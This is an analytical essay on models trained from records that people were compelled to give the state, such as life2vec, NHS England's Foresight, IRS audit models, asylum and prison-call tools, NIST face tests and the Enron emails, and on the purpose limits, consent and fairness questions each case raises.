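*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) describes life2vec, a language model trained on people's lives written out as text. The data came from two national registers covering about six million people. One records every taxable income a resident receives, with details such as job type, working hours and home municipality. The other records hospital visits and diagnoses. People have little choice about being in either, since they can't hide a salary from the tax authority or get hospital treatment without leaving a record. The researchers used data from 2008 to 2015 on about 3.25 million people aged 25 to 70 with regular income.

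Each entry becomes a short sentence in an artificial language of about 2,000 words, called tokens. A token can stand for a job type, a municipality, one of 704 categories of diagnosis or one of 100 income levels. If the translator lived in Denmark, a month's pay might become "translator", "Aarhus" and "income level 62", and a broken wrist might become "wrist fracture" and "emergency patient". The software adds her age and the date to each event and puts the events in order.

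In their preprint *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues describe hiding some of the tokens and training the model to predict them from the rest. They also trained it to recognise whether events were in the right order. In a second stage, they trained it to answer a particular question. The 100 income tokens began as arbitrary labels, but after the first stage the model had placed them all in order from lowest to highest.

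The main task was to predict whether someone aged 35 to 65 would survive the four years after 1 January 2016. Few people die at those ages, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would nearly always be right. The researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives such a model 0 and a perfect model 1, and corrected it for people whose outcome was unknown, such as emigrants. On a sample of 100,000 people, life2vec scored 0.41, 11% better than the other methods the researchers tried.

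That is a good result for research but would be a poor basis for decisions about individuals. Suppose 200 people in a group of 10,000 will die, and a model flags 200 people as likely to die. If 84 of those flagged die, the model scores about 0.41, even though it wrongly flagged 116 people and missed 116 deaths.

The researchers also predicted how people would answer ten questions about how outgoing they are, using data from 9,794 people who had filled in a personality questionnaire for another study. The predictions were weak, though mostly better than chance. Still, as with Target's baby shower registry, someone could use what the model learned from these volunteers to guess the answers of millions of people in the compulsory register who never saw the questionnaire.

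Danish rules forbid using life2vec to profile people, make automated decisions about them or extract records that it may have memorised. Researchers may publish aggregate results, including ones based on the model's predictions, and governments may use those results to develop policy. Savcisens and colleagues call the model a research prototype and want it audited, particularly for fairness to different groups, before anyone uses it to inform Danish policy.

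The researchers didn't need consent from everyone in the registers, because the work counted as research and statistics under the GDPR. That status also partly exempts the project from people's right to have their data erased. The researchers worked with records stripped of names, addresses and identity numbers, and the data stayed at Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, which logs every use. Companies based in Denmark can also apply for access, but only for scientific purposes.

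These rules keep training separate from decisions about individuals only while somebody controls the model. If a developer published the weights, an insurer abroad could ignore the Danish rules. Savcisens and colleagues urge caution but think the model could be relevant in other European countries, so it might one day affect people who were never in a Danish register.

### The pandemic collection of GP records

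British researchers have built similar models from health records alone. *SurvivEHR*, by Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues, describes one trained on 7.6 billion events from 23 million patients of general practitioners (GPs), Britain's family doctors. Another model, Foresight, is larger, and many of the records it was trained on come from an emergency collection that began in 2020.

Early in the pandemic, researchers and officials were sending GP practices more requests for data than they could handle. The British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) asked the health service for help. NHS Digital, which later became part of NHS England, proposed to collect the records centrally and deal with the requests itself. The BMA and RCGP supported the plan.

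In May 2020 every GP practice in England received a legal notice to supply patient data. Practices also received an "invitation" to take part, but Londonwide LMCs, the body that represents London's GPs, warned in *Covid-19 mandatory data collection* that the law required them to accept. The collection includes patients' diagnoses, medicines, test results and vaccinations. According to NHS England's *GPES Data for Pandemic Planning and Research (COVID-19) (GDPPR)*, it was still running in 2026, and NHS England has taken new data every month since March 2024.

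In the blog post *Why are we centralising GP data to support research during the pandemic?*, Peter Short, the doctor in charge of GP data at NHS Digital, promised that NHS Digital would use and share the data only "for coronavirus purposes". He said representatives of the BMA and RCGP would review every request for access, an independent group would examine requests for individual records, and a public register would list the details.

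The law compelled the practices, as record holders, to disclose the data, but it did not compel their patients. Patients had given their doctors the information as conditional disclosure, many of them years before the pandemic, when no such notice existed.

Patients had two ways to object, and neither worked fully. A "Type 1" objection tells a GP practice not to share a patient's identifiable records for purposes other than their own care. The notice could have overridden these objections, but NHS England (2026) says it agreed with the doctors' bodies and the National Data Guardian, an official who advises on patient confidentiality, to respect them. The collection should therefore have excluded the GP records of patients who objected in time, but their hospital records could still have reached Foresight.

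The other is the national data opt-out, which covers research and planning more widely. NHS England didn't apply it when collecting the GP data, because practices had a legal duty to supply them. When NHS England gives researchers access, it decides case by case whether to apply the opt-out, and generally doesn't for Covid research. Its public description of Foresight doesn't mention either opt-out. If it treated the project as Covid research, the national opt-out probably had no effect. Whether patients could refuse therefore depended on whether training this model was Covid research.

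### What the developers built

Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history from the events recorded so far, much as autocomplete predicts the next word. It then adds that event to the history and predicts the one after it. The developers can simulate many possible futures this way to estimate a risk. If a heart attack appears within a year in 30 of 100 simulated futures, the estimated risk is 30%.

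An earlier version of Foresight used records from London hospitals. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the national version on de-identified data about roughly 57 million people, covering over 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The developers' slides, *Foresight* (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson, 2025), give about 8 billion events, while their poster, *Foresight-SDE* (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues), gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events. The national model has 243 million weights, which is small by chatbot standards, and training took four days on eight graphics processors.

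The developers' first argument is that training on more people's records includes patients who get left out of medical research. Chris Tomlinson, the lead researcher, said in NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* that a model meant to benefit all patients, with all conditions, needs training data that covers them all. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would have about 570 patients among 57 million people, but only 15 among the 1.5 million whose hospital records trained the earlier version. The developers also hoped to find high-risk groups of patients early enough to treat them, and to help the health service plan.

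The developers also took serious steps to protect privacy, and accepted limits that few companies training on chat messages accept. Both the records and the trained model stay inside NHS England's secure computing environment, where only approved researchers can work. Amazon and the software company Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data, the model or its outputs. The research centre that arranged access involved members of the public in reviewing and approving the project, and the developers wanted patients and the public to shape any guidance on using the model.

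The developers acknowledged that they could use the data only for Covid research. They planned to test whether Foresight could predict the risk of about 1,500 diseases in the 30 days after a Covid infection and over the whole of 2023. The range is wide because the pandemic also harmed people who never caught the virus, for example by delaying cancer diagnoses, and a model limited to lung disease would miss those harms.

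### Approval under an umbrella

The Foresight team worked under a wider agreement for research on Covid and other health conditions. Health Data Research UK, a charity, held the agreement on behalf of a consortium of universities. Representatives of the doctors' bodies discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight began in 2023, according to medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical privacy. The group's complaint to the data-protection regulator, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), argued that the charity's own board had approved the project, and that the doctors' representatives and NHS England's independent advisers had never reviewed it.

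The researchers announced Foresight on 7 May 2025. Eight days later, officials told NHS England's Advisory Group for Data (AGD) that this use of data was "novel" and that they were examining how such projects should be governed (*AGD minutes 15th May 2025*, 2025). So NHS England had begun to ask questions before the doctors complained, but only after the launch.

On 29 May the joint IT committee of the BMA and RCGP asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). NHS England agreed to the pause and had its own data protection officer start a review. According to the Advisory Group for Data's *AGD minutes 5th June 2025* (2025), NHS England had also told the consortium not to start any new projects under the umbrella agreement.

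David Wrigley of the BMA told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that the doctors hadn't known anyone was using the Covid data to train an AI model. He didn't want what patients tell their GP to reach AI models "without the full range of safeguards" (Pulse, *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*). The RCGP (2025) also worried that the data had gone "beyond its scope". Neither body called for a ban on training with GP records.

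medConfidential went further. It objected that ministers and researchers had described the records as "anonymised" or free of personal information, when they still contained detailed histories linked by a code. Its example was a woman who has given birth three times. Even in the five years that Foresight's data cover, three births can fall on hundreds of millions of combinations of dates, so anyone who knew her children's birthdays could probably find her record and read the rest of it. The secure environment makes such a search difficult and forbidden, but it doesn't make the records anonymous. The group also complained that nobody had assessed whether the model contained personal data.

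Even so, medConfidential accepted that the developers could have done the project safely by following the agreed process. It said there was no urgency, because the model was still locked inside the secure environment.

### Was it Covid research?

The strongest evidence of how far the Covid purpose had been stretched comes from eight other projects that were waiting to start under the umbrella agreement. In June 2025 the independent Advisory Group for Data reviewed them and asked whether Covid was central to each. Its *AGD minutes 12th June 2025* (2025) show that it supported four and rejected four, although medConfidential wrote that it rejected most. The rejected studies included one on hospital visits for dental problems and one on people in their last year of life. These look like ordinary health research, so the problem wasn't confined to AI.

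Nobody has published the result of a similar review of Foresight, which could have reached either conclusion. The planned tests concerned Covid and its effects, but the model learned to predict every type of event in the records. Only one of the three aims in the developers' slides is about Covid. The other two were to show that the NHS can train AI on national data and to stimulate debate about how it should use those data. Those two aims are reasonable for a health service, but they differ from what Short had promised.

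The advisers also pointed out that several of the eight projects would produce models, and that those responsible should know what people use such models for after a project ends. This is harder for Foresight than for a study that produces a table of stroke rates to answer a specific question, because people can use a general medical model to answer thousands of questions that nobody has asked yet.

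### The position since the pause

medConfidential sent its complaint to the ICO in July 2025. NHS England gave its advisers a confidential update in August, according to the Advisory Group for Data's *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025). In September the regulator answered a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight but withheld part of it, as the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records. NHS England's project page, last edited in July 2025, describes Foresight as paused. Neither NHS England nor the ICO appears to have announced a ruling or a restart.

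The government has widened the use of the pandemic collection. A 2026 direction allows NHS England to share the GP data with approved health studies if the patient explicitly agreed to take part or, where the patient lacked capacity, a relative or other adviser agreed. In *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* (2026), medConfidential objected that this broke the pandemic-only promise for the benefit of UK Biobank, a large research study. The objection has some force, since practices supplied the records under that promise. But these patients or their advisers gave permission, which nobody sought for Foresight.

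### Why did only one of them stop?

| | life2vec | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | About 3.25 million | About 57 million |
| Records | Income, work and hospital care | GP and hospital care, vaccinations and others |
| Permitted purpose | Research and statistics | Covid only |
| Individual consent | Not required | Not required |
| Main protection | Data held at Statistics Denmark, no decisions about individuals | Data and model held in NHS England's secure environment |
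| Outcome | Published | Paused |

The content of the records doesn't explain the difference well. life2vec used diagnoses, income and employment to predict who would die, which sounds at least as intrusive as Foresight. GP records may contain things people would tell nobody else, but the BMA and RCGP support OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing them. Practices must now open their coded records to OpenSAFELY for studies beyond Covid, according to Londonwide LMCs' *OpenSAFELY data extraction requirements*. Security doesn't explain the difference either, since both models relied on a controlled environment.

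The promised use of the data better explains the difference between life2vec and Foresight. Statistics Denmark gives access for research in general, so life2vec's developers didn't have to show that predicting deaths served a narrower purpose. Foresight's developers had to show that a general medical model fell within a promise to use the data for one disease.

Consultation probably mattered just as much. The doctors' bodies had been told they would see every request, but they learned about Foresight only after the model existed. OpenSAFELY shows that they can accept both compulsion and research beyond Covid when officials involve them. It doesn't show whether consultation or legal purpose mattered more, because OpenSAFELY had both the doctors' support and a new legal notice with a wider purpose.

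The doctors had backed a compulsory collection in 2020, so they were not objecting to compulsion itself. But compulsion made the promises more important, because these practices had to keep sending records every month, while a practice that shares data voluntarily can stop when it dislikes a new use. Instead of a right to refuse, they had a limit on what the data could be used for and a right to review requests.

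English GPs also had organisations with an agreed role in decisions about the data, which helps explain why their objection worked so quickly. Patients had no such role, and neither did the millions of Danes whose data life2vec used. The quieter response in Denmark is therefore not evidence that the public approved. Some Danes may have disliked the project but had no obvious way to stop it, and others may never have heard of it.

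Danes may also trust their authorities more with such data than people in England do. In England, care.data had already failed, and medConfidential notes that a plan for a permanent collection of GP records collapsed within weeks of its launch in 2021. But neither the Danish nor the English case includes a measure of trust, and they differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate its effect. The comparison also can't show whether life2vec's developers would have met resistance if they had used GP records.

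If NHS England restarted Foresight with the same data and model, but consulted the doctors and issued a new notice that allowed AI training, the doctors' response would show whether they had objected to the training or only to how it was approved. The developers could also test their main argument by training a second model on a smaller group, such as the patients who have agreed to research, and comparing the two on rare diseases. If the second model did nearly as well, they would have a much weaker case for including everyone else.

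## Models built from tax, immigration and prison records

Foresight and life2vec were built for research, not to single anyone out. But the IRS, the US immigration service and a prison phone company use software to pick out people for closer attention. At least some of that software was trained on records that people had little or no power to withhold.

### How the IRS learns whom to audit

For tax year 2014, the IRS audited about 0.5% of individual returns. To choose them well, it has to predict which returns understate the tax owed, which it can't tell from the return alone. This is hardest for self-employed people, because no employer separately reports their income. GAO's 2024 report *Tax Gap* cites an IRS estimate that people misreport about 1% of income when someone else also reports most of it to the IRS, and about 55% when others report little or none of it.

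The IRS audits some people at random. It sorts returns into groups, for example by income, and draws a random sample from each. Examiners then check the sampled returns almost line by line and record what each taxpayer should have reported. This gives the agency labelled examples, in which the return is the input and the examiner's correction is the output.

Ordinary audits can't replace random audits, because they cover only returns that already looked suspicious. If examiners had always audited restaurant owners and never translators, their files would contain many dishonest restaurant owners and no dishonest translators. A model trained on those files would keep selecting restaurant owners for audits.

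The random audits feed a scoring formula that the IRS has used since 1969. A higher score means an audit is more likely to be worthwhile. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general who audits the IRS, classifies the formula as a supervised learning model, although IRS managers don't call it AI. One IRS division used the formula to select about 29% of the field audits it closed in fiscal year 2023.

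A newer model is trained on nearly every individual return filed for a given year and doesn't need audit results. It estimates each line of a return from the other lines and treats large differences between the estimates and the filed return as risks. The IRS uses it on returns that the older formula has already selected, to suggest issues for an examiner to review. If the translator's return were among them, and she had claimed a $30,000 medical bill where the model estimated $2,000, the bill would probably be one of the three issues it suggests. The examiner can ignore the suggestion. Still, an unusual bill like this could make her look suspicious, as well as identify her in a dataset without names.

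The IRS has also tested a version that would itself choose which returns to audit. In a pilot, the audits it chose brought in more tax per hour, but more of them found nothing to correct. According to TIGTA, the agency hadn't decided whether to use this version.

### Does this serve the purpose of the tax return?

Training a model to check returns fits what taxpayers are told about the use of their data, and section 6103 allows it. Random audits go further, because the state compels people to open their financial records partly to supply examples for its models. GAO lists updating the audit selection models as one of the audits' three main uses, alongside estimating unpaid tax and improper payments. One test of a new use is whether the state could have demanded the same information for that use alone. Random audits come close to making that demand openly, and few people think they are an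 abuse of power.

These audits impose a burden because they can be stressful and expensive for people who have done nothing wrong. The IRS has cut the number from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to 4,000 for 2021, and it now uses AI to help choose the sample. For 2021, it drew 1,500 returns at random from groups covering all taxpayers and chose the other 2,500 because an audit seemed likely to change the tax bill a lot.

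Doing fewer intrusive audits also leaves the IRS with fewer examples to train models on. The sample used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500. In March 2026 GAO reported that IRS officials worried that staff cuts would reduce the number of audits, which might leave the agency without enough data to retrain its models when tax law changes.

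### Racial disparity without data on race

The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, using about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits. The paper found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, and even within that group Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants.

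To find out why, the researchers used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate different ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit. In the simulations, software designed to find people who had claimed too much credit chose Black claimants more often than others, but software designed to find the largest total of unpaid tax chose them less often.

Among people who claim the tax credit, those who underpay most tend to have business income, and they are disproportionately not Black. They hide so much of that income that they appear poor enough for the credit. Software that counts only the excess credit misses most of what they owe. Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules on which children a person may claim. Looking for all unpaid tax would recover more money, but each audit would cost more because checking a business takes longer than checking whether a child lives at an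 address.

What a model is trained to predict also affects how audits are distributed between rich and poor. Suppose one taxpayer has an 80% chance of owing an extra $500, and another has a 30% chance of owing an extra $20,000. A model that predicts who has made an error would select the first, while a model that predicts how much money an audit will recover would select the second, because 0.3 × $20,000 is $6,000 and 0.8 × $500 is $400.

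*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used the IRS's random audits to compare models that predict whether a taxpayer underpaid with models that predict how much they underpaid. More flexible models of whether someone underpaid were more accurate, but they moved audits from high earners to people on middle incomes. Models that predicted the amount moved audits towards high earners and raised more revenue. But when the software also had to maximise revenue per dollar spent on auditing, it chose almost only people on lower incomes, whom the IRS can audit cheaply by post.

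Audit results can be misleading training labels. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* explains that when a taxpayer doesn't answer an audit letter, the IRS counts the audit as one that changed the tax bill. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. A model trained on such results could mistake people who don't answer letters for people who cheat.

After the IRS acknowledged the disparity, it developed and tested two new models for selecting EITC claims and audited fewer claims, according to the official audit *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*. The agency had no results when the auditors reported. FedScoop describes IRS research that identified two possible causes of the disparity: outdated models, and poor data on where children live and their relationship to the claimant. Better data might make the audits fairer, but the IRS may have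 to compel families to disclose more, or take more records from other agencies, to get it.

The disparity shows that a model can use data for the purpose it was collected for and still treat people unfairly. Its discovery is also one of the best arguments for reusing compelled data. The researchers needed almost every tax return in the country, and they checked their estimates of race by matching some taxpayers to other government records. A strict ban on secondary use could have kept them from finding the disparity.

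### What outsiders can see of the IRS's models

GAO counted 126 active AI applications at the IRS in June 2025, up from the 10 the agency reported in August 2022. Some of the increase came from better counting, but the IRS had started 84 of the 126 within the previous three years. Of the total, 43 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. Others answer taxpayers' questions or rewrite old computer code, so the total is a poor guide to how many models were trained on tax returns.

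The IRS had marked 65 of the 126 as either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. GAO found that the agency's own list left out several AI tools that contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases. When TIGTA published its audit of the selection models, it blacked out many details of what goes into them.

The IRS has good reason to hide what triggers an audit, but this secrecy also prevents honest taxpayers from checking the models. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which could see the details, found that the IRS had no adequate way to show that its new models worked better in practice than the old methods.

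The IRS is also putting its records in one place, partly to support new models for choosing cases. TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026) reports that the new platform holds more than 360 million individual taxpayer records. Some users could still access taxpayer data after losing permission, although the inspectors found no sign that anyone had viewed records improperly. So even when the IRS trains a model for a legitimate purpose, gathering the data can make other uses easier.

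### Asylum stories as a check on other asylum stories

People who apply for asylum in the United States must describe in writing what they suffered and what they fear. USCIS, the immigration service, says it keeps these records to decide claims.

USCIS has used Asylum Text Analytics to compare these accounts. According to a 2022 official description quoted by Refugees International, an organisation that advocates for displaced people, the tool "employs machine learning" to find copied stories by "looking for common language patterns". Alma, an immigration services company, describes a similar tool listed in the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) AI inventory, a public list that federal agencies must produce of the AI they use. It measures how similar sentences in different applications are, and officers interpret the results.

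These descriptions don't make clear whether the tools were trained on past applications. Software of this kind usually turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A developer can train it on ordinary text from the web and then run it on asylum claims without changing its weights, or train it further on old claims so that it learns which phrases are common in honest ones. In both cases, officers need old applications to compare with new ones, so an applicant's story can affect someone else's claim even if no model learned from it. But if USCIS deleted the old files, a tool would still reflect them only if it had been trained on them.

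Looking for copied stories is fairly close to the purpose of the interview and the form, which is to help an officer decide whether a claim is true. Invented claims also take up time that officers could spend on people in danger. But two honest accounts can be similar because the applicants fled the same attack or had the same interpreter. A match may cast doubt on the earlier applicant as well as the later one, and the earlier applicant may not have known that the government would keep using her story this way.

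In December 2024 a lawsuit sought more information about Asylum Text Analytics. According to Refugees International, the complaint alleged that a privacy assessment was the only public information on how the agency used the tool, and that DHS had included the tool in its public lists only some of the time. This is one side's account of the dispute. Applicants would struggle to challenge the software if they didn't know it existed.

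The evidence of interest in training on government records is stronger for citizenship applications. *Automating Deportation* (2024), a report by the immigrant-rights group Mijente, describes a USCIS tool called "Predicted to Naturalize" that recommends decisions. Damian Kostiuk, who led data analytics at USCIS, said that data from the border agency and the State Department could help train naturalization algorithms and reduce their bias, according to ExecutiveGov. If USCIS did this, what someone told an official to get a visa could help train a model that judges other people's fitness for citizenship years later. That use is further from the data's original purpose than comparing asylum claims is, although reducing bias is a good aim.

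A third tool may not have been trained on applications. DHS's *DID(IT)* calls it a "rules and scoring engine" that finds risk factors in requests for immigration benefits before an interview. Staff can write such rules by hand, so the word "scoring" in an inventory doesn't prove that a model was trained on anyone's file.

The inventories have become more informative. Immigration Impact counted 105 active applications at the immigration agencies in the 2024 edition, up from 39 a year earlier, after the White House budget office asked agencies to disclose more. But FedScoop found that the January 2026 edition appeared to rely heavily on a process that exempts tools from "high-impact" status and the extra risk checks that come with it.

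### Mugshots and visa photographs as test material

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government, has tested face recognition software since 2000. Developers submit programs, and NIST measures how often each one identifies the right person. A NIST laboratory director testified to Congress that the 2018 test covered 127 programs and used 26 million mugshots of 12 million people, all supplied by the FBI (Romine, in *Use of Biometric Technologies at the Department of Homeland Security*).

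An arrested person has little choice about being photographed and may never be convicted. In 2019 the researchers Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont criticised NIST in the online magazine Slate for using such pictures without consent. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* summarises their findings that the test images also included visa applicants from Mexico and elsewhere, sexually exploited children, and people who had died. In one dataset of mugshots and pictures of the dead, 47.5% of the photographs showed Black people, who made up 12.6% of the population.

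NIST replied that other agencies had collected the images for their own missions. It said the photographs used to test software for child exploitation investigations had stayed at DHS, and that it had followed the rules on human research when using other agencies' datasets. The reply addressed security and legality but not the complaint about consent. Both sides could be right, because the research rules often let scientists use existing government records without the consent of the people in them.

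When NIST tests a company's software on its own computers, the company receives a score but not the pictures, and the test doesn't change the software's weights. But Biometric Update also reports that NIST released some of the datasets for companies and individuals to download. The release matters more than the test because a company with its own copy could train on the pictures as well as test with them.

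Tests can also influence training indirectly. A developer whose program does badly on older faces in a test on mugshots may collect more pictures of older people and train on those. The mugshots then affect the next version of the program even though they are not in its training data.

There is a good case for testing this software on real police photographs, because police use it to find suspects and a wrong match can lead them to an innocent person. Romine reported that the best programs failed in only about 0.25% of searches, and that most failures involved facial injuries or photographs taken many years apart. For the most accurate programs, the gap was 17 years or more. Recent photographs of volunteers couldn't have revealed the effect of such long gaps. NIST was also using mugshots to study whether accuracy differed between groups of people.

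The critics wanted more regulation rather than more varied datasets. A more accurate program makes fewer mistakes about people whom police arrest often, but it also makes those people easier to track. Whether the test helps them depends on how police later use the software, which NIST doesn't control.

### Seven years of calls from Texas prisons

Securus Technologies, a Dallas company, runs phone and video calls for many American jails and prisons. In December 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that in 2023 Securus had begun building AI tools from its recorded calls. Prison Phone Justice, a campaign for cheaper prison calls, summarises the report in *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*. Securus trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. It had also spent a year testing a broader model at places it wouldn't name.

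The software scans calls, texts and emails for signs of crime and passes what it finds to human agents, who decide what to do. Kevin Elder, the company's president, said the aim was to notice when crimes are "being thought about or contemplated". According to Futurism, the exact sources of the calls are unknown, but they reportedly include prisons, local jails and immigration detention centres.

Securus tells prisoners that it records their calls, but they probably don't know that it may train a model on the recordings. Even if they knew, they could do little about it, because a recorded call is often the only way to speak to their families. Bianca Tylek, who leads the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises, objected that Securus was "actually charging them while collecting their data". The recordings also include the people prisoners call, such as a daughter who hasn't committed a crime but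 has to accept the same conditions to talk to her father.

Securus says its AI tools have helped to disrupt human trafficking and gang activity, Business of Tech (2025) reports. Prisons have an obvious reason to look for threats and smuggling, and they did so before they used AI. Since 2019, jails have used a system called Verus to search calls for keywords and transcribe the ones it flags, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. A language model could improve on this. Keyword software might flag a mother who says a film "bombed", while a model that considers the whole conversation might not.

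Judging the company's defence would require knowing how many crimes the model found that a keyword search would have missed, and how many innocent conversations the agents read. Software can also check every call, whereas staff could only listen to a small share of them.

Pricing decisions have since made the arrangement more controversial. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, adopted lower limits on what prisoners pay for calls. In June 2025 it postponed them, and on 28 October it voted to raise them by up to 83%. In state prisons the limit rose from 6 to 11 cents a minute, so a 15-minute call could cost $1.65 instead of 90 cents. Prison Phone Justice points out that the new policy also lets companies pass on the cost of recording and monitoring calls. Prisoners and their families could therefore end up paying for the system trained on their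 conversations.

Officials may also have a financial reason to keep paid calls as the only option. The Texas Tribune reports that the state and some counties take a share of phone call revenue.

### Whose purpose, and whose records?

The four cases differ in how close the new use of the records is to the original one, and in whether the software assesses the same people the records describe.

| Case | Why people provided the records | How close is the new use? | Whom does the software judge? | What remains unclear |
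|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS audit models | Legal duty | Very close | Taxpayers, mostly the same people each year | Many of the inputs |
| Asylum text tools | Condition of protection | Close | New applicants, perhaps earlier ones too | Whether past claims trained the tools |
| NIST face tests | Arrest, or condition of a visa | Distant | Nobody during the test, but many people later | Who downloaded the pictures, and why |
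| Securus models | Condition of calling home | Close for the prison, distant for the caller | Prisoners and the people they call | Which facilities supplied the calls |

Securus's model looks for planned crimes. This is close to the prison's purpose, since it records calls for security, but far from the purpose of a prisoner who calls to ask how his daughter is doing at school. Purpose limitation is usually based on the collector's purpose, so it protects people weakly when that purpose is to watch them. The problem is smaller for tax, because a taxpayer files a return so that the IRS can work out what she owes, and she can expect the IRS to check it.

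Using a model on the people whose records trained it can benefit them, though it may seem worse than using it on others. A model trained on Texas prisoners' calls will probably interpret Texas prisoners' speech more accurately than one trained on calls to a bank, and misinterpret fewer innocent remarks. Taxpayers also both supply the data and are subject to the models, which helps to protect them. Members of Congress, judges and newspaper owners all file returns, so people with influence have a reason to object if the models lead to bad treatment. The prison recordings are unlikely to include anyone with that kind of influence.

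Suppose Securus deleted its model and trained a new one on conversations that it had paid volunteers to record. This would resolve Tylek's complaint that prisoners have to contribute to the system for nothing. But the company would still check every call home for signs of crime, and most of the other objections would remain. Replacing the training data would do even less for the Black taxpayers whom the IRS audited too often, because much of that disparity came from what the agency chose to look for.

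NIST's tests are the furthest from the records' original purpose, but they may have harmed the people photographed less directly than the IRS's audits harmed some taxpayers. Using records for a purpose far from the original one is a good reason to ask for a justification, but that distance doesn't reliably predict how much harm the use will do.

The public also knows far more about the tax models than about the others, because GAO and the Treasury's inspector general can demand documents from the IRS and publish much of what they find. Much of the public information about the Securus models is what the company's president chose to tell a magazine.

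## Experiments on what a model keeps of the records it was trained on

Nobody outside the IRS or Securus can measure how much their models have memorised, because neither lets outsiders query the models or see the records. Researchers who study memorisation need a model they can query freely and a copy of its training data to check the answers against. To study the memorisation of personal details, they have usually used the emails of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. A US regulator collected those emails in an investigation, so the standard test of whether language models leak personal data itself relies on models trained on records that a government obtained.

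### From an investigation to a training set

In February 2002 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) began investigating whether companies had manipulated energy prices in the western United States. FERC can subpoena records, and Enron gave it the mailboxes of about 150 employees, mostly senior managers. Enron held the records, and its employees, who had written to colleagues, friends and relatives, disclosed nothing to the government themselves.

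In March 2003 FERC announced that it would publish nearly everything it had collected, and gave companies a week to comment. FERC's *Order Directing the Release of Information* (2003) argued that the public needed the evidence to understand the commission's decisions. Three respondents objected to releasing employees' personal information. FERC replied that it would usually protect such information but that "the current extraordinary situation calls for unusual action", and that redacting more than two terabytes of records would take too long. It gave companies from Friday to Monday to submit versions without Social Security numbers and similar details, but Enron sent nothing.

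One company warned that publishing confidential material would discourage firms from cooperating with future investigations. FERC accepted that this might happen but pointed out that it could then subpoena them. An agency that can compel disclosure depends less on firms' goodwill, so it may have less reason to keep what it receives confidential.

The emails went online on 26 March. Employees phoned FERC's hotline to complain, Enron went to court, and on 7 April a federal appeals court ordered FERC to take the emails off its website. Staff then reviewed 124,697 documents that companies and individuals wanted removed. The totals in FERC's *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004) add up to 29,085 documents, about 23%, that the commission marked for permanent removal. Some of these contained Social Security numbers, home phone numbers or performance reviews.

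According to the Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015), Leslie Kaelbling of MIT bought the Enron emails, researchers at the institute SRI repaired the data, and William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University distributed it. They were working on a project to build a software assistant. Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, counted 619,446 messages from 158 users.

The emails later became part of the Pile, a large open collection of text for training language models. They make up only 0.14% of it, according to *The Pile* (2021), but a model trains on each email twice in every pass through the data. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) lists GPT-Neo, GPT-J and several other models trained on the collection. It also states that the Enron dataset was created to help investigate the company's accounting, but FERC collected the emails while investigating energy prices.

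### Cleaning up afterwards

Ten years after the release, the software company Nuix found more than 10,000 items containing private information in a version of the emails that lawyers used to test their tools (Dissent, 2013, *Nuix and EDRM republish Enron data set*). Of these, 572 together contained thousands of people's national identity numbers, and 532 concerned highly personal matters such as illness or legal trouble. EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset* reports that the distributor has withdrawn two earlier versions because they contained personal information. Another version, *Enron FERC email corpus in native PST*, leaves out 1,015 of about 1.2 million messages, 156 of them because they revealed serious or stigmatised medical conditions. Its makers still don't guarantee that the rest is free of personal information.

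Supporters of reuse say people have had plenty of time to object. *SARA* (2024), which built a search test from the Enron emails, argued that former employees had been able to ask for removal for over ten years. This opt-out works badly for the friends, relatives and customers who wrote to Enron staff and may not know their messages are in the collection. *Searching Personal Collections* (2024) notes that even the mailbox owners never gave informed consent.

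Researchers still disagree about what uses of the emails their publication permits. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) trained on over 465,000 of them and described them as a public regulatory record. *EmailBench* (2026) instead wrote new emails for its test, though it kept real names and addresses. It cautioned that public availability alone doesn't establish permission to reuse every item.

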